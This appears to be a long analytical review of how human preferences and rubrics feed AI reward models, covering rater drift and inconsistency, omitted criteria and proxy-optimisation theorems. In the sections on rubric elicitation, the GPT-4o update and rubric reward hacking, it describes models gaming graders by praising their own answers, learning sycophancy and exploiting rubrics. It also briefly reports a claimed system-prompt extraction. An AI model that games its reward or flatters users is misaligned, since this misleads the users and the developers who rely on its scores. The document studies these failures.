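People may not know their criteria until they have seen some answers. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this in nine practitioners who build products with language models. They used EvalGen, which helps developers write automatic checks for a model's output. In the standard task, a model read 100 tweets, picked out up to three well-known people or things from each, and described them. The practitioners chose criteria, marked outputs as good or bad, and then saw how well the automatic checks matched their marks.

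Participants needed criteria to mark the outputs, but the marking itself led them to change those criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them first required every item the model picked out to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require this of only most items. One participant twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier marks.

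Participants could also agree on a criterion's wording but disagree about its meaning. All of them wanted no hashtags in the output, but one thought the model should ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to list "Nike" without the symbol. The automatic check looked only for the symbol, so it suited the second participant but not the first. A survey that asked both people to rate "no hashtags" would have recorded the same preference for each.

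Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't completely determine their criteria before judging outputs. They doubt that more time would help, and compare the process to how teachers revise a marking scheme as they find common errors and how courts keep changing their standards with new cases. But a study of nine people who had at most 40 minutes with the tool can't establish that criteria never settle. The participants were also deciding what a product should do, and those decisions may be less stable than a rater's taste in everyday answers.

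The study also doesn't show whether drift improves the criteria. Someone who relaxes "all" to "most" may have realised what they wanted all along, or may have lowered their standard to fit what the model can do. A researcher can use the new criterion to predict that person's next judgement in either case, but a developer setting a standard needs to know which happened.

CoVal reduces the problem by having participants rank four answers before they rate or write any criteria. But a future model could produce an answer unlike any of the four and reveal a concern that nobody had written down. The validation study tested this only weakly, because all its answers were versions of one that the crowd had already seen.

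### Adding criteria during training

Criteria can become outdated quickly when a model trains on them. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a rubric that people wrote for each prompt, with an average of 10 criteria for general requests and 18 for expert questions in science and mathematics. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

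Such a rubric can't cover everything the model will do. In one example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards any answer that mentions limewater turning milky, so an answer that adds irrelevant chemistry gets the same score as one that doesn't. Models can also learn to praise their own answers, for instance by stating that their advice is the most relevant, which can lead the grading model to score them too highly.

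Rezaei and colleagues therefore update the rubric throughout training. For each prompt, they compare eight answers from the current model with eight from an earlier version. OpenAI's o3-mini looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, they add about eight criteria to the rubric before the next update.

They justify this with a bound on the harm from missing criteria. If the true reward is a weighted sum, the error in each training update is at most

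S × (|u₁| + |u₂| + … + |uₘ|)

where each u is the weight of a missing criterion and S measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. Adding a missing criterion with the right weight lowers this limit. But the new criteria come from o3-mini, and adding one that people don't care about introduces a new error.

The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with several kinds of rubric. The table shows win rates in percent for the model they trained on general requests. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are public tests that use language models as judges. The length-controlled column corrects for the judges' preference for longer answers.

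| Criteria used in training | Own test set | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 62.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Human-written plus a fixed general list | 59.1 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| Human-written plus new ones from single answers | 64.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Human-written plus new ones from pairs | 68.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Drawing new criteria from pairs of answers gave the best results in every column. But on AlpacaEval, correcting for length shrank the improvement over human-written rubrics from 8.6 points to 2.4 and almost eliminated the lead over the fixed general list. A variant that always compared the current model with the original one did slightly better on this measure, at 31.5%. The model trained on expert questions gained less than two points on reasoning tests.

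The new criteria often concerned evidence, practicality, organisation and attempts to game the rubric. These themes are general enough to go on a fixed list, which again suggests that prompt-specific criteria may be applications of a smaller set of standards. The experiment shows that updating a rubric can help training, but because language models proposed the criteria and judged the results, it doesn't show that the updated rubric is closer to what people want.

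### Principles from raters' reasons

Raters' own explanations can keep a language model from inferring the wrong reason for a choice. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which raters explain their choices. A user writes a nonsense sentence about a "flurk". Two answers politely ask what it means, and the rater prefers the longer one. The rater wrote that the shorter answer seemed snarky and dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase the question in English. Someone who saw only the choice might have inferred a preference for detail.

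Bell and colleagues used such reasons to extend the Inverse Constitutional AI method of Findeis and colleagues. In their version, Grounded Constitutional AI, a language model turns each written reason into general principles. The researchers group similar principles, summarise each group, and keep the five that best predict raters' choices. They add five more from a PRISM survey that asked people, before they chatted with any model, what principles AI should follow.

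People mentioned different things in the two sources. The table shows how often their statements contained keywords for each theme.

| Theme | Reasons for choices (HelpSteer2) | General statements (PRISM) |
|---|---|---|
| Directness | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Factual accuracy | 25.1% | 33.1% |
| Safety | 2.5% | 10.7% |
| Fairness | 0.7% | 11.5% |
| Tone | 3.6% | 25.5% |

Different people wrote the two sets of statements, which may explain some of the gap. But a rater has no reason to mention safety if both answers are safe, so a list drawn only from raters' explanations of their choices will tend to leave out standards that current models already meet.

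Bell and colleagues asked 51 people to compare their ten principles with ten from the original method. Forty-one preferred the new list for their own use, and 10 preferred the old one. When asked which list should govern AI for the US population, 40 chose the new one and 10 chose the old one. But when another 50 people rated principles one at a time, their ratings of the two lists did not differ significantly on most measures, and they rated the old principles as somewhat fairer.

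Bell and colleagues conclude that people judge a list by how well its principles work together. A simpler explanation is that people judge it by what it covers. All 70 comments about valuing safety, ethics or fairness were in favour of the new list, and readers who see one principle at a time can't tell that a list omits safety.

The comparison also can't show whether raters' reasons improved the principles, because the new list added the general statements at the same time, and those were the richer source of the qualities people praised. A fair test would leave out the survey and compare principles inferred from choices alone with principles drawn from choices and reasons. It would also measure how well each set predicts new choices, since the 51 people said which standards they wanted, which may not match how they would choose between two answers.

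The two lists did affect training differently. Bell and colleagues trained one copy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, on each list and examined the copies' answers to 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. The copy trained on the new list made harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of its answers, compared with 37% for the other copy. The two copies' scores on tests of general knowledge and social bias were nearly identical. Principles that raters rarely mention when explaining ordinary choices may therefore matter a great deal when a user asks for something dangerous.

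## Raters who disagree with each other or with themselves

A model with one weight per criterion assumes that raters weigh the criteria alike and that each rater would make the same choice if asked again. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt the more basic assumption that raters always have a preference before someone asks for one.

### From non-attitudes to genuine preferences

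In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that, on several issues, people's answers to the same survey questions at different times were only weakly related. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, and researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues put non-attitudes at one end of a spectrum and genuine preferences at the other.

| Kind of response | Where it comes from | Suggested treatment |
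|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to answer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | The task goes wrong, for example because the rater misreads it | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real value or taste, perhaps a weak one | Use it for training |

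To place a rater's response on the spectrum, they check whether the rater is consistent. The rater can score the same item twice, score it in two wordings, see a pair of answers in the opposite order, or judge several items that involve the same value. Scores that change over time suggest a non-attitude, and scores that change with the wording suggest a constructed preference. None of these checks would detect a disagreement between two raters who each apply "helpful" consistently but take it to mean different things, such as "informative" and "emotionally supportive".

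PRISM contains 44 cases in which a person scored the same answer from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. Of these, 25 were classed as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater scored the same chatbot reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced once and evasive the other time.

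The 44 cases show that such reversals happen but not how often, because the researchers picked them for their differing scores. The paper's broader counts don't establish the rate either. For what looks like the same similarity threshold, the main text reports 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683, and an appendix reports 24,138 out of 43,933. The larger count may include different answers to the same prompt, which a rater could reasonably score differently. A changed score also doesn't prove that the rater had no preference. PRISM participants usually scored several models' answers to their opening message, so the score for a greeting may have depended on the answers that appeared with it.

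In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words. A rater's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the average scores for the two reactor prompts differed by 15 points, so many raters may have seen a difference that the researcher did not.

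### Whether filtering removes noise or people

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. Their abstract also says that filtering moved mean ratings by over 13 points out of 100, but that figure is the gap between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half, who rated prompts 13.2 points lower on average. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about half that gap, or 6.6 points.

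This analysis measures a rater's inconsistency on a theme, such as privacy, as the variance of their scores within that theme divided by the variance of equally many scores drawn at random from the same rater. It doesn't measure whether raters give different answers to the same prompt, so someone who thinks that some privacy questions are harmless and others dangerous can count as inconsistent, even if they would give the same scores next week.

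Filtering out inconsistent raters may remove an opinion along with any noise, because raters with higher inconsistency tended to find prompts less harmful (a correlation of −0.65). In simulations with five raters per prompt, using only the more consistent raters changed 17 majority labels, while using only the less consistent ones changed 11. The filter would exclude many people with a more permissive view of harm, though not mainly one social group, since demographics and politics barely predicted inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

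Repeating items would be a fairer way to filter raters. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. A developer could then drop raters who contradict themselves and keep those who consistently hold an unpopular view.

Whether a developer should drop any raters also depends on what the raters are for, which Coyne (2026) examines in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. If raters extend the designers' judgement to new cases, the designers can overrule or remove those who depart from it. If they supply evidence about a fact, it makes sense to prefer reliable raters. But if they supply evidence about a community's views, or have authority as a representative sample of the public, the developer can expect disagreement, and removing people with unusual views distorts the result. A rater with such authority may have a claim to be counted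 even after changing their mind.

### What raters disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* examined disagreement between raters in two datasets, MultiPref (four raters per pair of answers) and HelpSteer2 (three to five). Raters preferred different answers on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which everyone had only a slight preference or none. The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, several of which could apply to one pair. The table shows six of them.

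| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The remaining categories concern refusals. In MultiPref, raters often disagreed about which of two refusals was better.

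Most of these causes would fit on a list of named criteria. The raters apparently disagree about how much length, formatting or complexity they want, much as the CoVal participants wrote criteria that no single answer could meet. The researchers conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, not mistakes. However, they inferred the causes from the answers without asking the raters. Most pairs of answers differ somewhat in length, so length is an easy explanation to find. Coding a sample of undisputed pairs the same way would show whether length differences are more common when raters disagree.

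Standard reward models treat pairs that divide raters much like pairs they agree on. A model trained on HelpSteer2's combined 1-to-5 scores separated the two answers by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner and 1.34 points when they had strong preferences in both directions. Using a small gap to detect divided pairs gave AUCs of 0.40 to 0.49, no better than guessing. Language-model judges showed the same problem. On MultiPref, a judge named a winner in 74% of divided pairs and 73% of agreed ones.

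As one remedy, *Diverging Preferences* proposes predicting both a mean score and a variance for each answer. An answer that some raters love and others hate can then have a middling mean and a high variance. Predicting both raised the AUC for detecting pairs of answers that divide raters from 0.46 to 0.62 on MultiPref and from 0.48 to 0.58 on HelpSteer2, with no loss of accuracy in predicting raters' choices. The improvement is modest, and the variance doesn't show which criterion divides the raters.

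In *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), three people looked at 150 pairs of answers and estimated how many of ten people would prefer each answer. A reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the prompt had one correct answer, but at only 0.57 when it had several. The researchers then had a language model vote ten times on each training pair, and trained a new reward model to leave a larger gap between the two answers' scores when the votes were unanimous. The correlation for prompts with several correct answers rose to 0.63. However, the test was small, and ten votes from one language model are a poor substitute for the votes of ten people.

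### Changed answers in kidney allocation

A rater of AI answers who seems inconsistent may be responding to something the researcher didn't measure. Studies of kidney allocation avoid this problem because, as in Goldberg's clinical data, participants see only a few known features. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, each patient had five features: years of life gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, hours of work possible after the transplant, and obesity.

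Participants judged 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled. The analysis covers the 52 people who gave at least 300 answers. They gave their own most frequent answer over 99% of the time on the three easy pairs and 86–88% of the time on the three controversial ones. Only five people never changed an answer on any of the six pairs.

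Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people changed their answers. On the controversial pairs, they took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. Boerstler and colleagues also fitted Bradley-Terry weights for each person and found that answers were less stable when the two patients' scores were close (a rank correlation of 0.54 between stability and the gap in scores).

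The Bradley-Terry model predicts this pattern, so raters can change their answers on close calls even if the weights they give the criteria stay fixed. These changes are still a practical problem, because close calls are the most informative pairs for estimating the weights.

Most people also agreed with themselves far more than with others. On the most evenly divided pair, participants chose patient A 53% of the time overall, while the average person gave their usual answer 86% of the time. At these rates, two answers from different people would match about 50% of the time, and two from the same person at least 76% of the time. Much of the disagreement was therefore between people with fairly steady views, so it was not all noise.

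Boerstler and colleagues tested whether people's decision rules changed by fitting a separate model to each person's choices in each session. Models of the same person agreed on 80% of all possible pairs of patients, compared with 73% for models of different people. Models of a simulated person who always followed one rule agreed on 89%. The researchers take the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that people changed their rules between sessions.

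But the simulated person never wavered on a close call, so ordinary noise around fixed weights could also explain the shortfall. The small gap between 80% and 73% may also understate how much people differ from one another, because the models compared between people used all of each person's sessions, and the extra data should have made them more precise. Researchers need to repeat questions both within and between sessions to distinguish momentary wavering from a lasting change of mind. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) did this with 1,410 participants.

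### Thresholds and rules that depend on other features

A person whose choices are stable can still follow a rule that a weighted sum misdescribes. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about how they would allocate kidneys. Some ranked the features by importance, some ignored certain features to simplify the decision, and some awarded each patient points. Ten of the 20 described thresholds or other non-linear uses of a feature. Four changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements. People can describe their own rules wrongly, as with Hoffman's psychologist D, but the rules they describe are still worth examining because they affect a linear model in different ways.

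An invented rater gives a penalty of 1 to patients who used to have at least three alcoholic drinks a day, and objects to nothing else. If patients are equally likely to have had anywhere from zero to five drinks, the best-fitting straight line has a penalty of about 0.26 per drink. This line underestimates the step from two drinks to three, where the true difference is 1, and predicts a difference of 0.51 between three drinks and five, where the rater sees none. The researcher chose the right criterion but measured it in the wrong form, and replacing the number of drinks with a yes-or-no feature, "at least three drinks", removes the error.

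The simulated person in Boerstler and colleagues' study compared waiting times first, considered dependents only if those were equal, and continued down a list in the same way. A weighted sum can reproduce this rule perfectly when features take only a few values and each weight is large enough to outweigh all the later ones together. But the model would wrongly imply that the person trades features off against each other.

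A rule can be impossible to reproduce if one feature determines whether another counts. For example, a rater might give a kidney to the patient who would gain more years of life, but choose the one with more dependents if the difference is five years or less.

| Patient | Years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 14 | 1 |
| C | 18 | 0 |

This rater chooses A over B and B over C, because each pair is close in years and the rater then decides by dependents. But the rater chooses C over A, because those two differ by eight years. No model that gives each answer a single score can reproduce all three choices, and this includes black-box reward models as well as linear ones. Boerstler and colleagues acknowledge that the Bradley-Terry model assumes such cycles don't occur, and they leave the effect of that assumption to future work.

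### Opposite weights that cancel out

Even if every rater follows a simple weighted sum, a shared weight can hide what they care about. In an invented example, one group of raters has a weight of +1 on detail and another has −1. The two answers in each pair differ only in detail, by one unit. The table shows what happens as the group sizes change.

| Raters who want more detail | Fitted shared weight | Two raters agree | Accuracy with shared weight | Accuracy with group weights |
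|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 61% | 73% | 73% |
| 70% | 0.37 | 52% | 59% | 73% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 73% |

In the last row, the regression would suggest that detail doesn't matter, although every rater cares about it as much as in the first row. In the middle row, it would suggest that raters mildly prefer detail, although no individual rater has a mild preference.

The even split also makes the usual estimate of the noise ceiling misleading. Two raters agree only half the time, as they would by chance, so the estimated ceiling is 50%. That is correct for a model that has no information about the rater, but a model that is given the rater's group can reach 73%.

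A defender of named criteria can reply that the list was right and only the shared weights were wrong. A model can keep the same named criteria and give each rater or group its own weights, just as a context-conditioned model gives each prompt its own weights.

Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights this way for each participant, and Movva and colleagues found that raters differed in how they weighed paragraphs against lists. Fitting separate weights for each person fully solves the problem of cancellation, but it requires much more data from each person. Every participant in Boerstler and colleagues' analysis made at least 300 choices, and the weights covered only four or five features. If a rater judges only 20 pairs of AI answers, a model can't reliably estimate that rater's weights for 20 criteria unless it also uses data from other raters.

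Group weights need less data, but the researcher has to choose the groups. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) found that reward models trained on Community Alignment did much worse on raters with at most a secondary education when those raters' choices were not in the training data. This seems to support giving the group separate weights, though almost all of these raters came from a second round of recruitment, so the education label may partly be a proxy for how they were recruited.

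Separate weights also can't help when a rater has no preference to estimate, or when a rater's rule produces cycles. If two raters mean different things by "helpful", the model may give them different weights even though they have the same values. A developer who offers everyone the same assistant must still settle on one level of detail. Averaging the two groups' weights would give zero again, but keeping them separate would at least show the developer that users need a way to choose.

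## What happens when a criterion is left out

Giving each group of raters its own weights can fix a model that lists the right criteria, but it can't make up for a missing one. When researchers fit the weights, the missing criterion's effect can get mixed into the weights of the listed criteria. When developers then train a system on the resulting score, the system isn't rewarded for the missing quality and may sacrifice it to improve on the qualities that are scored.

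### How the other weights change

Suppose raters give each answer a score that depends on two features, detail and length, both standardised:

score = w₁ × detail + w₂ × length + noise

A researcher who never thought of length fits the score with detail alone. Least squares then sets the weight on detail to its covariance with the score. Detail has a covariance of 1 with itself, ρ with length (where ρ is their correlation) and 0 with the noise, so the fitted weight is

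w₁ + ρ × w₂

If a model leaves out length, and longer responses tend to be more detailed, the fitted weight for detail includes part of the effect of length. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Suppose the true weights are 0.3 for detail and 0.5 for length, and the correlation between detail and length is 0.6. The fitted weight for detail is then 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6, which is twice its true weight. Collecting more ratings doesn't remove the bias, because it doesn't depend on sample size.

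The table keeps the same true weights and changes the correlation. It assumes that the score is standardised too.

| Correlation | Fitted weight on detail | Variation explained by detail alone | Variation explained by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0 | 0% | 16% |
| 0 | 0.30 | 9% | 34% |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 36% | 52% |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 56% | 61% |

In the last row, leaving out length makes the weight on detail two and a half times too large but reduces explained variation by only five percentage points. The better the listed criteria predict the missing one, the more their weights are distorted and the less the fit worsens. LMSYS's regressions show the same distortion in real votes, with the weight on lists more than tripling when length was left out.

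Preference judgements are choices, not scores, so researchers usually fit them with logistic regression, which adds another distortion. Logistic regression measures weights against a fixed amount of randomness in raters' choices. The part of length that detail can't predict acts as extra randomness, and this shrinks the fitted weights. If the features are normally distributed, the weights shrink by a factor of roughly

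√(1 + 0.35v), where v = w₂² × (1 − ρ²)

With the original numbers, v is 0.16 and the weight on detail falls only from 0.60 to about 0.58. But if the omitted criterion had a weight of 2 and no correlation with the others, every other weight would shrink by about 35%. In logistic regression, omitting a criterion changes the other weights even when it is uncorrelated with the remaining criteria, although the ratios between those weights stay about the same. This is one reason not to compare the size of a weight between studies that used different lists.

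### Excluding a criterion on purpose

Korbak argued for a fixed list because it lets a designer leave out a preference that raters have but shouldn't pass on, such as a liking for flattery. Omitted-variable bias limits how well this works.

Suppose raters' true weights are 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.5 for flattery, and the scores on these two criteria have a correlation of 0.6. Answers one standard deviation more flattering than average will then score, on average, 0.6 standard deviations higher on helpfulness.

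| How the designer treats flattery | Weight on helpfulness | Average gain for the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Includes it | 0.3 | 0.68 |
| Leaves it out of the regression | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Fits it, then drops its term | 0.3 | 0.18 |

Leaving flattery out of the regression removes less than half of the reward for it, because part of its weight shifts to helpfulness. A designer can remove more by measuring flattery, including it in the regression, and then ignoring its term when scoring answers. LMSYS does this in style control, where it estimates the weights on length and formatting but ranks models without them. Even with the flattery term ignored, the flattering answer gains 0.18, because its helpfulness score is still higher.

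### Why optimisation can make neglect costly

The second harm arises when developers optimise a system for the incomplete score. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when this leaves people worse off than before.

In their model, a state s of the world consists of L attributes that a person values, and more of any attribute is always better. Resources are limited, so a constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C rises with every attribute, rules out states that have too much of everything. The person gives an AI system a proxy objective that covers only some of the attributes, and the system raises the proxy as far as the constraint allows.

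Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. The proof is that otherwise the system could lower an omitted attribute a little more and use the freed resources to raise a listed one.

The lowest possible value might still be tolerable, so the second theorem gives two conditions under which the person is certain to lose. The first is that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact.) The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Optimisation then eventually pushes utility below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy covers. If the compactness condition fails, this guarantee does not hold for at least one incomplete proxy.

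Diminishing returns are typically enough to satisfy the compactness condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase uses. If total utility and total resource use are each a sum over the attributes, the condition holds when each sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows and the resources needed for a further unit never become negligible.

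A small invented example meets these conditions. An answer has two attributes, detail (x) and accuracy (y), which compete for the same effort, so x + y can't exceed 0. Its value to the user is

10 − e^(−x) − e^(−y)

and the proxy rewards only detail.

| Detail (the proxy) | Accuracy | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 6.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 8.0 |
| 1 | −1 | 6.9 |
| 2 | −2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | −3 | −10.1 |

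At first, raising the proxy improves the answer, because the answer starts with too little detail and more accuracy than it needs. After the second row, every gain in the proxy makes the answer worse. A developer who checked quality only during the first step would conclude that the proxy was sound.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some remedies work within their model. One is to forbid the system from changing any omitted attribute. If the proxy values the listed attributes as the person does, any change that raises the proxy then also benefits the person. But someone has to know which attributes to protect, and in the example this rule would prevent any improvement, since the system can't add detail without reducing accuracy.

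Another remedy is to change the proxy during optimisation. At each step, the person lists the attributes with the highest sensitivity, and the system pursues them for a short time. In the first row of the example, the sensitivity of detail is 2.7 and that of accuracy is 0.4, so the person should list detail. In the second row, both are 1, so the person should stop. The proof assumes that the system doesn't waste resources or move faster than the person can respond. The two remedies can be combined by listing only the most and least sensitive attributes at each step and holding the others fixed. This leads to the best possible state but needs the assumptions of both remedies.

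### How well the theorem fits language models

Some trade-offs between an answer's qualities are unavoidable. A more complete answer is usually less concise, and readers have limited attention. But the theorem assumes that each quality can be adjusted separately, which a language model's training can't do. Adding a source may make an answer both more detailed and more accurate, and early in training many qualities can improve together.

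The theorem also describes optimisation that never ends, whereas developers stop training at some point. A penalty for moving away from the original model also slows optimisation. It resembles the rule against changing omitted attributes, but it discourages all changes, including the ones developers want.

A muddled summary can do only limited harm, so "arbitrarily bad" is a poor description of most chat answers. Much worse outcomes are possible when a user acts on medical advice or a system carries out tasks itself.

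Other assumptions make the theorem too optimistic. It assumes that more of every attribute is better, but too much detail or agreement can spoil an answer even if nothing else gets worse. It also assumes that the proxy measures the listed attributes perfectly, but a language model makes errors when it scores answers.

Rezaei and colleagues' bound avoids most of these assumptions. It uses the total weight of the missing criteria to limit the error in a single training update, but it doesn't show whether errors add up or cancel out over many updates. The theorem is best read as showing how leaving out criteria can turn early gains into losses, not as a forecast for any particular system.

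### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is the best-known case of a company training a widely used assistant towards a quality it didn't want. OpenAI published two accounts of it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

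Adding a signal can have this effect even if nobody removes anything. In an invented example, a flattering answer loses 1 point on the primary signal and gains 2 on user feedback. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, flattery lowers the answer's total score by 0.4 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it raises the total by 0.2, so the system learns to flatter even though the score on each signal is the same.

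None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, although the company had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reaction over the testers' doubts, which it later called the wrong decision.

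The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the later account, it said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let behaviour problems block a launch even when user tests looked good. It also planned to offer users an optional early trial and give more weight to testers' impressions.

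OpenAI's Model Spec already had a whole section on avoiding sycophancy, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025). However, the company's launch tests did not include this criterion. In its accounts, OpenAI also mentions no reward signal devoted to sycophancy, only a primary signal that happened to discourage it. A developer can therefore omit a criterion in practice even when its written standard includes it.

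The case is weaker evidence about causes. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published neither the weights on its signals nor an experiment that removed one change at a time. Fortune also reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt from before and after the rollback and found changes that could have caused the flattery. The system prompt clearly mattered to some extent, since OpenAI used it to reduce the problem on the Sunday night. The case also doesn't show that an explicit penalty for sycophancy would have been enough.

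Users who tried the update liked it, and thumbs-up data may have predicted their next thumbs-up very well, so this also isn't a case of failing to predict what people choose. The data left out users' longer-term interest, which a rating of a single answer can't easily capture.

### Black-box reward models fail too

A defender of short lists can reply that systems also learn to exploit black-box reward models, which have no list of criteria that could be incomplete. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic experiment. It used an existing reward model, called the gold model, in place of human raters, a set-up that Go and colleagues later copied. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers for training smaller reward models.

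As the researchers optimised answers for the smaller models' scores, the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, it followed the formula

gold score = d × (α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, the standard measure of how far the answers have moved from the original model's. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α / 2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues found this formula using n up to 1,000, then tested its predictions with n up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula.

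Larger reward models and more ratings reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing. A stronger penalty for departing from the original model did not raise the gold score at a given distance from that model, and had about the same effect as stopping early. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues did not find a clear law for the amount of data, and that later work found the same rise and fall in methods without a separate reward model.

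Random error alone can't explain the fall. If a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, each extra point of score brings half a point of true quality on average. Quality then rises more slowly than the score, but it never declines. Gao and colleagues therefore infer that something else contributes to the fall, or that the noise doesn't fit these assumptions. For instance, the reward model's errors might become larger or more systematic as the answers become less like the ones it was trained on.

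This supports part of the defender's reply, since both the smaller reward models and the gold model read the whole text. A complete list of criteria wouldn't end overoptimisation either. But a black-box model "omits nothing" only in the sense that it could take anything in the text into account, and it still has to learn from raters' choices. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed most of the factual errors in confident answers. A reward model trained on such choices could largely ignore accuracy even though nobody had left it off a list. Neither Gao and colleagues' experiment nor Go and colleagues' version of the test could detect this kind of gap.

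### Rubrics under optimisation

Prompt-specific rubrics, which Rezaei and colleagues used for training, can be exploited too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the harm caused by bad checking from that caused by an incomplete rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using rewards from either a weak checker (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three more capable models from different companies then rechecked the answers.

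The weak checker's errors were a serious problem. Early in the medical training run, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak checker had newly marked as met, and by the end it rejected 65%. With the strong checker, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak checker often accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, or gave credit for a claim that the answer only implied.

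The problem remained even with better checking. In the medical run with the strong checker, the panel of three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original, untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The table shows how their ratings without rubrics changed, on a seven-point scale.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
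| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

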